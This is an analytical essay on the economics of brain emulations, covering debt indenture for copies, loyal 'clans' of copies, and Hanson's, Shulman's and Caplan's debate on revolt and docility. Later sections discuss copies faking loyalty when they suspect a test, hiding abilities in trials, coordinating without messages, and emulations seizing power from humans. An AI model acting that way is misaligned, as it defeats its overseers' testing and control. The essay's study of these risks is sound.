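All servants borrowed roughly the same amount, so the most productive ones should have repaid it soonest and served the shortest terms. Galenson tested this on contracts for 812 servants who registered in Middlesex in 1683–84 and 3,187 who registered in London between 1718 and 1759. Adults normally served four years, and merchants seem to have offered the most valuable ones cash instead of a shorter term, so Galenson compared the terms of servants under 21. The table shows some of his estimates for the London group, holding other recorded characteristics constant.

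| Characteristic | Difference in term |
|---|---|
| Aged 15 rather than 20 | 26 months longer |
| Aged 18 rather than 20 | 4 months longer |
| Metal or building trade, rather than no recorded occupation | 4 months shorter |
| Able to sign her name | 1 month shorter |
| Going to Maryland rather than Pennsylvania | 4 months longer |
| Going to Jamaica rather than Pennsylvania | 3 months shorter |
| Going to Antigua rather than Pennsylvania | 5 months shorter |

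Skill shortened terms most for the youngest. A skilled boy of 15 served 21 percent less time than an unskilled boy of the same age.

People signing an indenture evidently thought about what would happen when it ended. Servants going to the West Indies got shorter terms because they had less to look forward to. The work was hard, many servants died, and large sugar estates had taken the land that freed servants once hoped to own. In 1675, the Council and Assembly of Barbados complained to the king that they could get few English servants because they had no land to offer them afterward, "which formerly was their main allurement".

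Destination also affected who signed. Abramitzky and Braggion (2006), in *Migration and Human Capital*, used the terms of 2,066 contracts to infer qualities such as health, strength and education, which merchants could partly see but the records omit. By this measure, the mainland attracted better servants than average and the West Indies worse ones. Perhaps the most capable people chose places where freedom would be worth more to them, though merchants also influenced who went where. If emulations behave similarly, a lender whose contracts offer poor prospects after release will lose the best templates to lenders who offer better ones.

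Grubb (1985), in *The Market for Indentured Immigrants*, distinguishes indentured servants, whose contracts set a fixed length of service, from redemptioners, who owed a fixed sum for the voyage and bargained after landing over how long they would serve to pay it off. Grubb (1988), in *The Auction of Redemptioner Servants, Philadelphia, 1771–1804*, analyzed 4,455 German and British contracts and found that servants earned as much on average as free laborers, counting the voyage and other benefits. Shippers restricted redemptioners' search for a master, but competition among buyers kept the terms fair. Only the poorest 45 percent of the German immigrants became servants.

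Competition did not protect every indentured servant. The American Philosophical Society's *Length of Indenture* describes Catherine Biesman, who came from the Philadelphia almshouse and was recorded as "mulatto." It attributes the length of her contract to her race, since people of color commonly had to accept longer terms. If buyers and courts doubt that emulations are people, emulations might also have to accept longer terms, even in a competitive market.

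These records suggest that poverty made people sign, whether or not they were docile, though the records don't measure temperament. Masters then had to keep them from leaving. Runaways usually had to serve extra time, often several times as long as their absence, and some colonies whipped or even executed them. Runaways also lost their freedom dues.

*The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (Galenson, 1984) traces indenture from its appearance in Virginia by 1620 to its abolition in 1917. It dwindled in the British colonies as slavery grew, then returned after slavery ended as a way to bring Asian workers to the Caribbean and South America. While slaves were replacing servants in the fields, planters kept using indentured craftsmen and managers. If the law allowed people to own emulations, indenture might likewise survive mainly in skilled work.

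### When the debt never ends

Colonial servants could repay the voyage in a few years because they produced much more than they cost to keep. *Does Bound Labour Have To Be Coerced Labour?* (Grubb 1997) reports that about 80 percent of a German servant's yearly work in Pennsylvania covered living costs, 7 percent covered freedom dues and 13 percent repaid the voyage. Over four years, that 13 percent adds up to about half a year's work. An emulation might take much longer to repay her debt, because competition would push her wage close to her running costs.

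As an illustration, suppose that a copy owes 100 for her hardware. Each year she earns 5 more than she needs for energy, repairs and other running costs, and she pays all of it to the lender. Without interest, she would be free in 20 years. With interest, the number of years is

n = ln(S / (S − rD)) / ln(1 + r)

where D is the debt, S is her annual surplus and r is the interest rate. At 4 percent, she owes 4 in interest in the first year, so her payment reduces the debt by only 1. She needs about 41 years to repay it. At 6 percent, she owes 6 in interest and can pay only 5, so the debt grows. After 41 years she owes about 265, and she will never be free. At exactly 5 percent, she pays the interest forever and still owes 100.

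The next table keeps the interest rate at 4 percent and changes the surplus.

| Annual surplus | Years to repay 100 |
|---|---|
| 27.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 28 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 4.5 | 56 |
| 4 or less | Never |

To earn her release in four years, as a colonial servant did, she would need more than five times her surplus. If her surplus falls from 5 to 4, she never earns it. With running costs of 100 a year, a wage cut of less than 1 percent, from 105 to 104, is enough to cause this.

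Competition tends to produce this result, because investors will keep paying for copies until a copy's surplus only covers the interest the money could earn elsewhere. At that point, a copy who borrowed the full price of her hardware can't reduce her debt, even if her lender has been honest.

A lender can also make the problem worse for people who have already signed. Suppose a lawyer agrees to a 41-year debt when few copies of her exist. If the lender then pays for ten thousand more, wages may fall so far that none of them can repay. A fixed term would protect her, because she would still leave on the agreed day and the contract holder would bear the loss. But once wages had fallen, nobody would offer new borrowers a short term.

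She can't necessarily repay sooner by running faster. At ten times the speed, she produces ten times as much but needs roughly ten times the hardware. If her debt and surplus both rise tenfold, she still takes 41 calendar years to repay, which feel to her like 410. Hanson also expects interest rates to rise as emulations speed up, if faster workers can make wealth grow faster. Running slower doesn't help her repay either, because she earns less while interest accrues at the same rate per calendar year. It does help free emulations who are short of money, and Hanson thinks the option would keep some of them from falling into slavery.

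An endless debt isn't always bondage. If an indebted copy can choose her job, move elsewhere and transfer the loan to another lender, she is in much the same position as a copy who rents the computer she runs on. The debt becomes bondage if the lender can choose her work and stop her from leaving until she has repaid him. If her wages are too low for her ever to do so, he keeps that power permanently.

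Copying creates another way to make a term endless. The holder of a four-year contract could run a copy for one day less than four years, delete her, and start again from the template he saved on her first day. Every copy would have a four-year contract, but none would go free or receive freedom dues. To prevent this, the contract would have to forbid early deletion or require him to release one copy for every term he started.

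### What lenders, masters and borrowers look for

Lenders want people who can earn well above their running costs and who keep their promises. In the illustration, even a small risk of default matters. Suppose that the lender could earn 4 percent safely, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that the copy will disappear and leave him with nothing. To break even, he must charge

1.04 / 0.99 − 1 ≈ 5.05 percent

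At that rate, interest exceeds her whole surplus of 5, so she never repays a debt that would otherwise take 41 years. A borrower whom everyone trusts could go free even if she is no more productive than a less reliable one who never does. The difference would be smaller if the lender could repossess a borrower's hardware, but he can't repossess her training, and an emulation who escapes over a network takes her skills with her.

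Immigrant servants posed a similar risk. Grubb (1985) compared their prices with those of resident servants and estimated that buyers discounted later years of service by about 25 percent a year. Immigrants were more likely to fall ill or die, but Grubb suggests they may also have been more likely to run away because they had received most of their pay in advance, in the form of their voyage. An indebted copy is in a similar position, since she receives both her hardware and her existence on the first day.

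Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the whole family of copies. Some masters used a similar safeguard with apprentices, whose parents could be liable for their misconduct. Such safeguards matter more with copies, because copies are likely to default together. If one copy decides it would be better off disappearing, thousands of others in the same situation will probably decide the same. A lender who finances many copies therefore needs a template who keeps her word even when she would gain by breaking it.

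Keeping promises is different from docility. A debtor who takes her contract seriously may refuse any order it doesn't cover, while a docile debtor may stop paying if someone else gets control of her computer and tells her to.

Someone who buys a fixed term of labor has more use for docility. His worker will go free on the same day however much she produces, so he has to rely on orders, supervision or extra rewards. A debtor who pays from her own earnings has a reason to work harder without any of these, so debt favors self-motivation as long as she can expect to finish paying. In the illustration, raising her surplus from 5 to 6 frees her 13 years sooner.

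A right to resell the contract favors docility even more. An indentured servant's contract could be sold to a planter she had never met, whereas craft masters generally couldn't resell their apprentices' contracts. If lenders trade emulations' contracts, the next buyer will care little about a worker's devotion to one master and will want one who obeys whoever holds the contract.

The borrower needs enough foresight to compare the years she gives up with what she gets afterward. She also needs a reason to want release, such as a project of her own. Wanting release can make her easier to manage, because freedom dues and the threat of extra years affect only a worker who wants to leave. But it also makes her reluctant to sign a bad contract.

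If terms are short, that reluctance does little harm to anyone. A proud and independent lawyer can put up with orders for four years if she then owns herself. Her master doesn't have long to profit from docility, so he has good reason to prefer skill. After a few rounds of contracts, most workers of this kind would be free and could decide whether to make more copies, much as they would under self-ownership.

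Long terms attract different people than short ones do. Suppose the copy in the illustration could keep her surplus of 5 a year indefinitely once free. At a discount rate of 4 percent, this would be worth 125 on the day of her release. When she signs, it is worth about 107 if her term is four years, but only 25 if it is 41. The people who accept a 41-year term will mostly be those who like the work anyway and those who don't think far ahead. A lender who depends on voluntary repayment should prefer people who like the work, because someone who ignores the distant future may also ignore the consequences of default. A master with guards and friendly courts has less reason to care about the difference.

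If an indenture never ends, nobody can motivate the worker by promising release or threatening to postpone it. A master who controls the worker's labor then makes the same calculation as an owner, and prefers docility whenever it reduces spending on coercion by more than the value of the lost output. A lender with a claim only on the worker's income still does best with someone who earns a lot, likes the work and keeps promises.

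### A promise the copy remembers making

If the lender saves the template just after the original signs, every copy wakes up with the same fresh memory of agreeing to the debt. A child who inherits a parent's debt has no such memory, so a copy has more reason than the child to regard the debt as her own.

Once the copy is made, she and the original have different interests, because only the original keeps her old life. If the lender also pays the original a fee for signing, she may be tempted to accept harsh terms that the copy will have to live with. One remedy would be for them to draw lots after copying to decide who keeps the old life and who takes on the debt. An emulation who might end up in either position has good reason to read the contract carefully. If she makes a thousand copies, she has only one chance in 1,001 of keeping her old life.

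A copy may remember her promise and still break it. Colonial servants also signed their own contracts, yet so many ran away that every colony passed laws against it. Grubb (1997) compares this to speeding. He wants the police to enforce a speed limit on his own street, but he will speed past other people's houses if he can, and he dislikes getting caught. Similarly, a copy might think her contract fair, want other debtors to honor theirs, and still leave if she saw a chance. Her consent may make her more willing to accept enforcement, but it gives her no particular reason to be loyal to the person who enforces it.

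An indebted copy is more likely to resent her contract if it turns out differently than she expected. A copy who agreed to 41 years and then learns that she will never finish, because her lender made ten thousand more of her, has good reason to feel cheated. A limit on the number of copies could matter to her as much as the interest rate. The age of the template matters too. If the lender starts a copy from a ten-year-old template, she remembers agreeing to terms that made sense at the wages of that time.

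Lenders would also be tempted to save the template when the borrower was most enthusiastic. A copy who works for an afternoon may stay enthusiastic until the job is done, but one who is 30 years into her term may have little in common with the person who signed.

Emulation would let a lender address this problem by running one copy through the whole 41 years before the borrower signs, then letting the borrower talk to her. At a thousand times human speed, this would take about 15 days. The experienced copy would have to serve the term without such advice, and her wages might not match those of later copies. But she could tell the borrower what the work was like, whether she had kept wanting to be free, and whether she would sign again.

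## The clan of loyal copies

An indebted copy puts up with her contract because she expects a reward for herself at the end. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, an Oxford seminar, thought that competition might favor workers who ask for no such reward. He expected the most successful emulations to form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He compared these groups to social insects and multicellular life. Bees in a hive are close relatives, and the cells of a body share nearly all their genes. Copies of one person also start with the same memories and aims.

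### Running only the best hour

People get tired, distracted and bored, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman suggested saving an emulation's state regularly to find the moment when it works best. For each short task, the clan would start a copy from that moment, delete it when the task is done, and give the hardware to the next fresh copy. Hanson thinks emulations could feasibly save themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so a clan would have plenty of moments to choose from.

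Suppose Ada, the contract lawyer whose hardware costs 100 a month, works 12 hours in every 24 and drafts one and a half times as fast in her best hour as in an average working hour. Hardware that runs only copies of that best hour works around the clock at the faster rate, so it produces three times as much. The hardware cost of her usual monthly output falls from 100 to about 33. When a job needs an afternoon of reading first, one copy does the reading, the clan saves her state again, and short-lived copies of the informed lawyer draft the clauses.

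That gain comes only once. Shulman expected more from repeated training experiments, in which the best copy from each round becomes the template for the next. Hanson notes that employers would want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, presumably because they keep only the best trainee. If a thousand copies take different courses and their output afterward has a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best will typically be about 16 percent above average. Ten such rounds would more than quadruple output. The real gain would be smaller, because some winners would be lucky and there would be less to improve in later rounds. But the gains would still accumulate, and if the methods that work on Ada don't work on anyone else, rival clans can't catch up by copying those methods.

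A thousand copies training for a year cost 1,200,000 in hardware before any of them earns anything. The clan can't recover that money if somebody sells cheap copies of the improved template, and Shulman expected the temptation to do this to be greater than with any software today, because labor would be a much larger share of business costs. Patents and copyrights might help, but a loyal clan needs them less because its members can limit their own numbers without a court forcing them to, as Ada's clan did to keep up its wage.

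### Why fear of deletion is expensive

A copy who fears deletion is a poor fit for a clan that relies on short-lived copies. If she runs for an hour and spends the last ten minutes looking for a way out, the clan loses a sixth of her work and also has to pay for guards.

The clan could offer to retire her instead. Hanson considers slow retirement very cheap, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to her speed. But a machine that runs hour-long copies at human speed produces 24 retirees a day. If each retires at a thousandth of human speed, after 42 days the retirees need as much hardware as the worker. At a millionth of human speed this takes 114 years, but by then the oldest retiree has lived only one more hour.

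For hour-long jobs, a clan doesn't need much loyalty. Like Hanson's plumber, its members only have to see being deleted afterward as something like forgetting an afternoon. Training experiments require more loyalty. Suppose a copy studies patent law for three years and comes second in the final test. No other copy has her memories of those years, so she can't easily see deletion as only forgetting. To accept it calmly, she has to care more about the clan getting the best template than about her own survival.

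Shulman thought that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, whether or not the later person is strictly the same one. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that she dies. As Shulman noted, the question covers only a person's successors, not her "copy-siblings", who are the ones who will benefit from the second-best patent lawyer's deletion. Other people might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier does for her country, or because they think they should make way for someone who will do more good.

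Loyalty among the copies also serves the founder's interests. If Ada makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, since otherwise each will pursue its own good at the other's expense. She therefore has a reason to train them to be more loyal than she is.

Competition could then make loyal clans more common. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage lets a loyal clan outbid self-concerned workers for the computers those workers need to stay alive. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, also expects strong selection against emulations who won't make short-lived copies. He thinks the survivors might come to place moral value on the clan rather than on each copy, much as many people protect a species at the expense of individual animals. They would probably still want at least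 one copy to survive.

### Testing loyalty and keeping it

A clan that relies on its members' sacrifices needs to know which copies will make them. Shulman would use psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the copies' software. A tester could offer a bribe to a thousand copies, threaten a thousand more, and tell another thousand that the clan has lost a war. None of them would remember the earlier tests. Direct observation is harder, because people who can port a brain without understanding it may not know what disloyalty looks like in the software. Hanson suggests that emulations might read the surface of one another's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states, which should be easiest between copies of the same person.

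Repeated tests can give a reliable estimate of loyalty, but they have to be very large. If 3,000 copies are offered a bribe and all refuse, the clan can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would accept the same bribe in the same situation. In an army of a billion copies, that could still mean nearly a million traitors.

A disloyal copy can also pass a loyalty test if she suspects she is being tested. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, and to behave especially loyally in unusual situations because they suspect a test. This suspicion would keep even a disloyal copy in line most of the time, but she would become dangerous once she found something the testers could not have faked.

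A copy that passes every test may still change its mind after a few years of work. Shulman proposes that each copy consent to deletion after a limited time, when a fresh copy of the same saved state takes over. To choose that limit, the clan could run a few thousand copies through a simulated month or year of the job, see when their loyalties start to shift, and replace working copies well before then.

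The clan has to update its template eventually, because a lawyer saved ten years ago doesn't know the current law. It has to teach one copy, save her as the new template and repeat the tests. Her values may have changed a little during the lessons. If the judges are copies of the previous template, whose values changed a little during their own lessons, the clan's values could change a lot over many updates without anyone noticing.

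None of this makes the copies good. A saved state keeps whatever motives the person had when the clan saved it, and testing only reveals those motives. The same procedure would produce a million incorruptible nurses or assassins, depending on the person copied. Shulman hoped that people would shape the first emulations "in benevolent directions" through selection, testing and upbringing, but whether that happens depends on the character of whoever does the choosing.

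### Police, armies and treaties

Shulman thought the greatest effects might be political. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, take a bribe or change sides. A government could instead staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted person, enough to assign an officer to every resident. The copies would all hold the same views, and the government could replace each one before those views changed.

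The officers' actions would depend on the template. Shulman wrote that they could ban weapons of mass destruction, control experiments on emulated minds or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. They could also maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Many tyrannies and some constitutions have ended because their guards lost faith in them, but nobody could count on these officers doing the same.

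Two governments of this kind could also make treaties that today's governments cannot. Suppose two states that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology. An ordinary inspector might miss a violation, take a bribe or steal military secrets. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams that include copies from each side's ruling clan, running inside a program whose code both sides can read. All members see the same sensor feeds, and each has her own way of raising an alarm. Their messages to the outside must be public and too short to hide a code. Afterward the inspectors return to their saved states, so they forget anything they saw that could help in an attack. Hanson describes a simpler device, a "safe" that holds copies of two emulations and lets out only one bit, such as a yes or no.

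These teams are better at making inspections trustworthy than at finding what to inspect. A state could keep a secret laboratory on computers it never declared. Shulman's answer was that the teams would observe and test everyone in the world for violations, but that is a lot of surveillance to accept for a treaty.

If many clans joined, the result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to control competition everywhere. Shulman thought emulations might want one because, without it, clans might have to adopt every change to their minds that raised output, including changes that risked insanity or the loss of everything they valued. He concluded that loyal clans increase the danger of a world government with bad values but reduce the danger of competition that nobody can stop.

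Loyal clans might also start wars that other people would not. In Shulman's example, a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attackers. Self-concerned people would see that as a 90 percent chance of death, while a loyal clan would see it as a loss of hardware that it could replace with the spoils. If the clan's economy still doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks.

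But hardware still has value to a clan that doesn't fear death. Hanson similarly expects emulations to fear the destruction of war even if they need not fear dying in it. During those ten weeks, any third power that had stayed out of the war would grow tenfold, so the example works best when no third power exists.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubted that so much loyalty would be worth what it would take to produce. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he observed that both evolution and human organizations produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Values match better within a firm than across a nation. If shared values were easy to produce, large groups would presumably have more of them.

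He suspected Shulman of picturing a mind's values as a small file that costs nothing extra to put into every copy. Human values may not separate so easily from everything else a person knows. A lawyer who spends ten years defending tenants learns housing law, and probably also comes to see landlords differently. A clan that wants her knowledge has to either find and undo the change in her sympathies or accept it.

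Brief copies of one template avoid that problem but lose what specialists learn. Suppose three copies of Ada each spend ten years in a different field: tax, patents or shipping. If nobody can merge their minds, the clan must either use one all-rounder for everything or keep three templates whose values have had ten years to drift apart. If each specialist is 30 percent more productive in her own field than the all-rounder, a clan that insists on the all-rounder needs 30 percent more hardware for the same work and will lose the business to a clan that uses specialists.

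Hanson also thought that people are already about as loyal to their teams as is useful, since genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped this loyalty. Increasing it further would probably reduce some other trait, such as mental agility. This objection is stronger against training than against selection, since a clan needs to find only one founder who is both very loyal and very mentally agile.

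His main alternative to loyalty was property, contracts and trade. A copy doesn't have to be loyal to anyone if she agreed, before copying, to end when her money runs out. Loyal clans would need courts anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would then take little extra effort.

Near-copies may also be able to cooperate without loyalty or contracts. Oesterheld imagines an emulation who makes 19 copies of herself and plays a donation game with them. Suppose each of the 20 can pay 10 to give every other player 1. A player who considers only the effects of her own payment keeps the 10. But if she expects the others to reason exactly as she does, she compares everyone paying, which leaves her 9 ahead, with nobody paying, which gains her nothing, so even a purely selfish copy can choose to pay. The same reasoning won't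 persuade a copy who already knows that she is the one to be deleted, because the others can't give her anything she would benefit from.

Hanson partly conceded the point in his reply. He said employers would find an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers doing a range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained emulation. Those workers would share values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He saw no reason for this to spread to a whole civilization.

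He seems right about ordinary trade under a working legal system, where contracts cost little and specialists are valuable. Courts are much less help against a pirate abroad, a rival state or a coup, which are the cases where Shulman's clans have most to gain from loyalty. These jobs may also be less specialized. A guard or a weapons inspector can probably start each week from the same saved state with less loss than a tax lawyer can. Loyal clans could therefore make up most of an army even if they did only a small part of the economy's work.

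### An order that harms the clan

Suppose Ada's clan hires out one of its copies to a law firm. Her supervisor tells her to let the firm save her state, so it can run as many copies of her as it likes without paying the clan.

A docile copy agrees to the supervisor's request because the supervisor is in charge. A copy who cares mainly about pay asks what she will get for it. A copy who cares only about keeping her promises refuses if her contract forbids it, though she may give in once her own life is at stake. A loyal copy refuses and warns the clan. If she can't get away, she deletes herself so that the firm has nothing to save.

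The order could also come from inside the clan. Suppose Ada takes a bribe and tells her copies to hand the clan's template to a rival. The docile copy obeys again. A loyal copy's response depends on whether she is loyal to Ada or to the aims they once shared. If she is loyal to those aims, she might refuse, and might even remove Ada from power.

A reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that identical values are not enough to make a superorganism. If every member thinks her own life matters most, they share the same value but none will sacrifice herself. The reader thought members would have to put their own lives below the group's needs "as expressed by this particular command hierarchy". That last condition makes loyalty close to docility. Anyone who captured the top of the hierarchy would control the whole clan. Members who judge for themselves are harder to capture but also harder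 to command, and because they are copies, they may all misjudge in the same way.

### Who could build such a clan

An owner has most of what he needs to create a loyal clan, since he can run the experiments, delete the failures and replace every copy on schedule without asking anyone. It is harder for him to control whom or what the copies are loyal to. If they are devoted to one another, they may hide their abilities in trials that set quotas for the rest, or work together against him. An owner who wants only obedience can do without clans, as Caplan expected. But if he wants copies to sacrifice themselves, he has to offer something a person could love more than her own life. A firm that sells contract drafting probably couldn't do that, though a government, a church or a revolutionary party might.

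A self-owned founder starts with copies who are loyal to her, but she lacks an owner's powers over them. Ada can agree to everything on behalf of the copies she is about to make, but each copy then owns herself and can change her mind. Starting every copy from the same saved moment avoids most of this problem, because a copy who works for a week has little time to change enough to leave. The danger comes from the few who work for years, such as teachers, managers and those who learn the new law for the next template. If one of them leaves and copies herself freely, she takes the clan's best training with her.

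Indenture suits such a clan less well, because a fixed term appeals to people who want a life of their own afterward, and they are reluctant to sacrifice themselves. A founder might still borrow to pay for her first thousand copies, and a lender should like a clan whose members would die rather than let it default.

Once running, a clan that Ada founded could look much like one that an owner built. In both, whoever controls the template decides how many copies to start, what to teach them and when to end them, and the copies don't object. The copies in Ada's clan could object if they wanted to, but she chose a template who wouldn't want to, and she replaces each copy before that can change.

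## Which workers would be more dangerous, and to whom

A copy who never objects is safe for whoever controls her template, but other people may have more to fear from her than from a rebel. Emulated workers could do harm in four main ways. They could seize power or property, which threatens anyone who holds either. They could carry out a harmful order, which threatens the commander's victims. They could hide their motives from an employer until they had a chance to act on them. Or their values could drift until people who trusted the original template would no longer trust its successors. Some precautions against one of these dangers make another worse.

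### The chance of a revolt

Humans would own almost everything when the first emulations started work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans could then live on their investments, like retirees. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Emulations would also have retirees of their own to protect.

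Caplan replied in his review on Econlib that emulations would have a very long time to change their minds, since they would experience millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. The calculation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the risk per generation and n is the number of generations in a year. Caplan doesn't give n, but 100 generations produce a risk of 39 percent. At 25 years per generation, that is 2,500 years of experience. If emulations run at a thousand times human speed, they get through only 40 generations in a human year, and the risk is 18 percent.

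Caplan picked the 0.5 percent to make a point, and nobody has a way to measure it. The formula also assumes that every generation faces the same risk, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that nine out of ten emulation economies would never expropriate humans, while the tenth has a 5 percent risk per generation. Someone who doesn't know which kind she lives in still faces a 0.5 percent risk in the first generation. But her total risk can't exceed 10 percent, however many generations pass, and each generation without expropriation makes it more likely that she lives in a safe economy.

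Emulations may not have generations in the usual sense. If a clan keeps restarting its workers from one saved state, the hundredth batch will probably make the same decisions as the first unless their circumstances change, in which case all the workers may become dangerous at once. The risk could also rise over time, because the first emulations would remember human parents and children, while later ones might have known only other emulations.

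Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, express a similar worry without assigning it a probability. If wars, revolutions and expropriations occurred at historical rates in the time that digital minds experience, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At a thousandfold speed-up, one upheaval per subjective century would mean ten per calendar year. They conclude that human safety would require extremely stable institutions.

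Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than Hanson intended. He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of human time, and said he could offer few guarantees about what comes after.

Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum in New York in October 2016. Caplan wrote in Econlib (2016) that Hanson admitted to a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say "at most, not at least", and wasn't sure what he had actually said. The 30 percent is therefore an upper limit. Caplan's own 40 percent was for expropriation, which humans might survive, so the two figures are forecasts of different events, although Caplan thought they agreed.

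### How far shared law would protect humans

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson quotes his 1994 explanation of why he thought revolts were rare. His example was that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He added that violence is more common between groups separated by geography and culture.

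That condition counts against his hope, because he also expects humans to live far from the emulations' cities. Friendship would be difficult in any case. If a human takes a minute to answer a question, the wait feels like almost 17 hours to an emulation running a thousand times faster.

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson relies on law instead of friendship. He compares the arrival of robots to immigration, and says people should mainly want newcomers to be productive and keep the peace, whatever their values. He makes exceptions for newcomers who might vote to overturn the law or who are unhappy enough to revolt. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, he compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. He says humans could prosper among them if the robots used the same law with each other as with humans.

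*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, starts from the opposite presumption. A stronger party would seem to gain by taking a human's property whenever

V − c > y

where V is what the property is worth, c is the cost of taking it, and y is the value of whatever the human could still produce. Cheap emulated labor would bring y close to zero, so humans would depend on c being high. Shared law raises c, because an emulation who helps to break it weakens her own protection against other emulations.

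The protection fails if emulations can make an exception for humans without putting anyone else at risk. The history of slavery suggests they can. Southern courts protected white people's property for generations while treating Black people as property, and few slave owners seem to have worried that they would lose their own rights.

Emulations might not need to break the law to harm humans. Bostrom and Shulman point out that when someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to either regulate their creation or modify "one person, one vote". Otherwise a clan could make ten billion copies of itself and vote to tax humans at 100 percent.

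### Whom docility protects

Caplan himself didn't expect a revolt, because he thought owners would select so heavily for docility that emulations would pose "no serious threat to mankind even in the long-run". He gave the 40 percent figure to show where Hanson's assumptions led.

Docility would probably make revolt less likely. If it cut the risk per generation from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, the risk over 100 generations would fall from 39 to about 5 percent. But Caplan's conclusion also requires that the people who give the orders pose no serious threat.

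Suppose a company wants to falsify its accounts and needs 100 clerks to go along with it. If each clerk independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting the fraud, at least one will almost certainly report it. The next table compares this case with more docile clerks, who each have only a 1 percent chance of reporting it, and with copies who all decide alike.

| Clerks | Fraud succeeds if each has a 10% chance of reporting it | Fraud succeeds if each has a 1% chance |
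|---|---|---|
| 100 different people | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| 100 copies of one person | 90% | 99% |

Most of the danger here comes from copying, but docility adds a lot even among 100 different people. When an organization depends on many people's cooperation, the few who refuse provide some protection against harmful orders, and an owner who selects for docility removes them. In the televised obedience experiment, agreeable and conscientious people tended to obey more, so a worker with an excellent record may also be more likely to carry out a harmful order.

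A docile template is also useful to anyone who steals it. Bostrom and Shulman note that an invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's production, whereas one who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and keep the output. An attacker with exact copies can also experiment on them to find psychological weaknesses, then exploit those weaknesses in every other copy. An independent worker would give him more trouble, though perhaps not for long if he is willing to hurt her.

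How much this matters depends partly on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation technology openly would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if those computers are bound to be insecure. They tentatively favor openness.

A lawful ruler can also become a tyrant while his staff keep obeying him. Shulman cites Caplan's own 2008 chapter, *The Totalitarian Threat*, on the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Caplan's docile workers would be well suited to serving such a government.

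Docility is also dangerous to the workers. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant person could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if there is market demand for compliance. They doubt that her informed consent would be enough to protect her. Outsiders would get little warning that anything was wrong, because the workers best placed to complain would be very unlikely to do so.

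### Workers who only seem content

An owner who selects for docility can observe only behavior. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidates are docile, and another 100 would resent the work but can hide it. If the owner rejects everyone who shows any resistance, he is left with 200 people, half of them resentful. If he picks one and staffs his entire workforce with copies, there is an even chance that all of them will resent him. Punishment makes this worse by giving the other 9,800 a reason to hide their feelings. If 200 of them learn to, three-quarters of those who pass will be resentful.

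People under coercion hide their plans. Slave buyers paid extra for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which suggests they couldn't tell by looking who would. Colonial servants ran away in large numbers from masters who presumably thought they would stay.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the same problem in an invented example. A company called OpenMind creates an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't a copy of any one person, but she has the abilities of a normal adult. Like a prisoner who doesn't share the prison's aims, she has a reason to behave well while OpenMind confines and tests her, so that it will release her.

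An owner can test workers by staging chances to escape, but these tests have the same weakness as a clan's loyalty tests. If 999 out of 1,000 apparent chances to escape are tests, a resentful copy does best to ignore them all, as a contented worker would. To find out what she wants, the owner has to convince her that a chance is real.

OpenMind often tests Emma by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped into the real world and could copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. Adjusting and retesting her can make the test less useful. Suppose each adjustment has a 10 percent chance of removing her resentment and a 5 percent chance of making it undetectable. If engineers keep adjusting her until she passes, the Emma who passes has a one in three chance of still being resentful. Rejecting her and testing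 somebody else would avoid this, although it would not catch people who were already good at hiding their feelings.

OpenMind also tests whether groups of Emmas will conspire. Copies are unusually hard to test for this because they may not need to exchange messages. If each can work out what the others would do after a certain event, such as a power failure, they can all act on the same plan. Testers would have to stage the event convincingly for a whole group.

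Workers who can quit have less reason to pretend they are content. A self-owned lawyer who dislikes her terms can ask for better ones or take another job. She may still flatter her boss, but her dislike is less dangerous to him than that of a worker who can't quit. A copy loyal to another clan is a greater risk to him, because she may work for him honestly only until her clan needs something he has.

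### Values that change

As with loyal clans, values can drift each time somebody updates a template. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies of a mind run from earlier saved states could observe the effects of a change to that mind, then approve or veto it.

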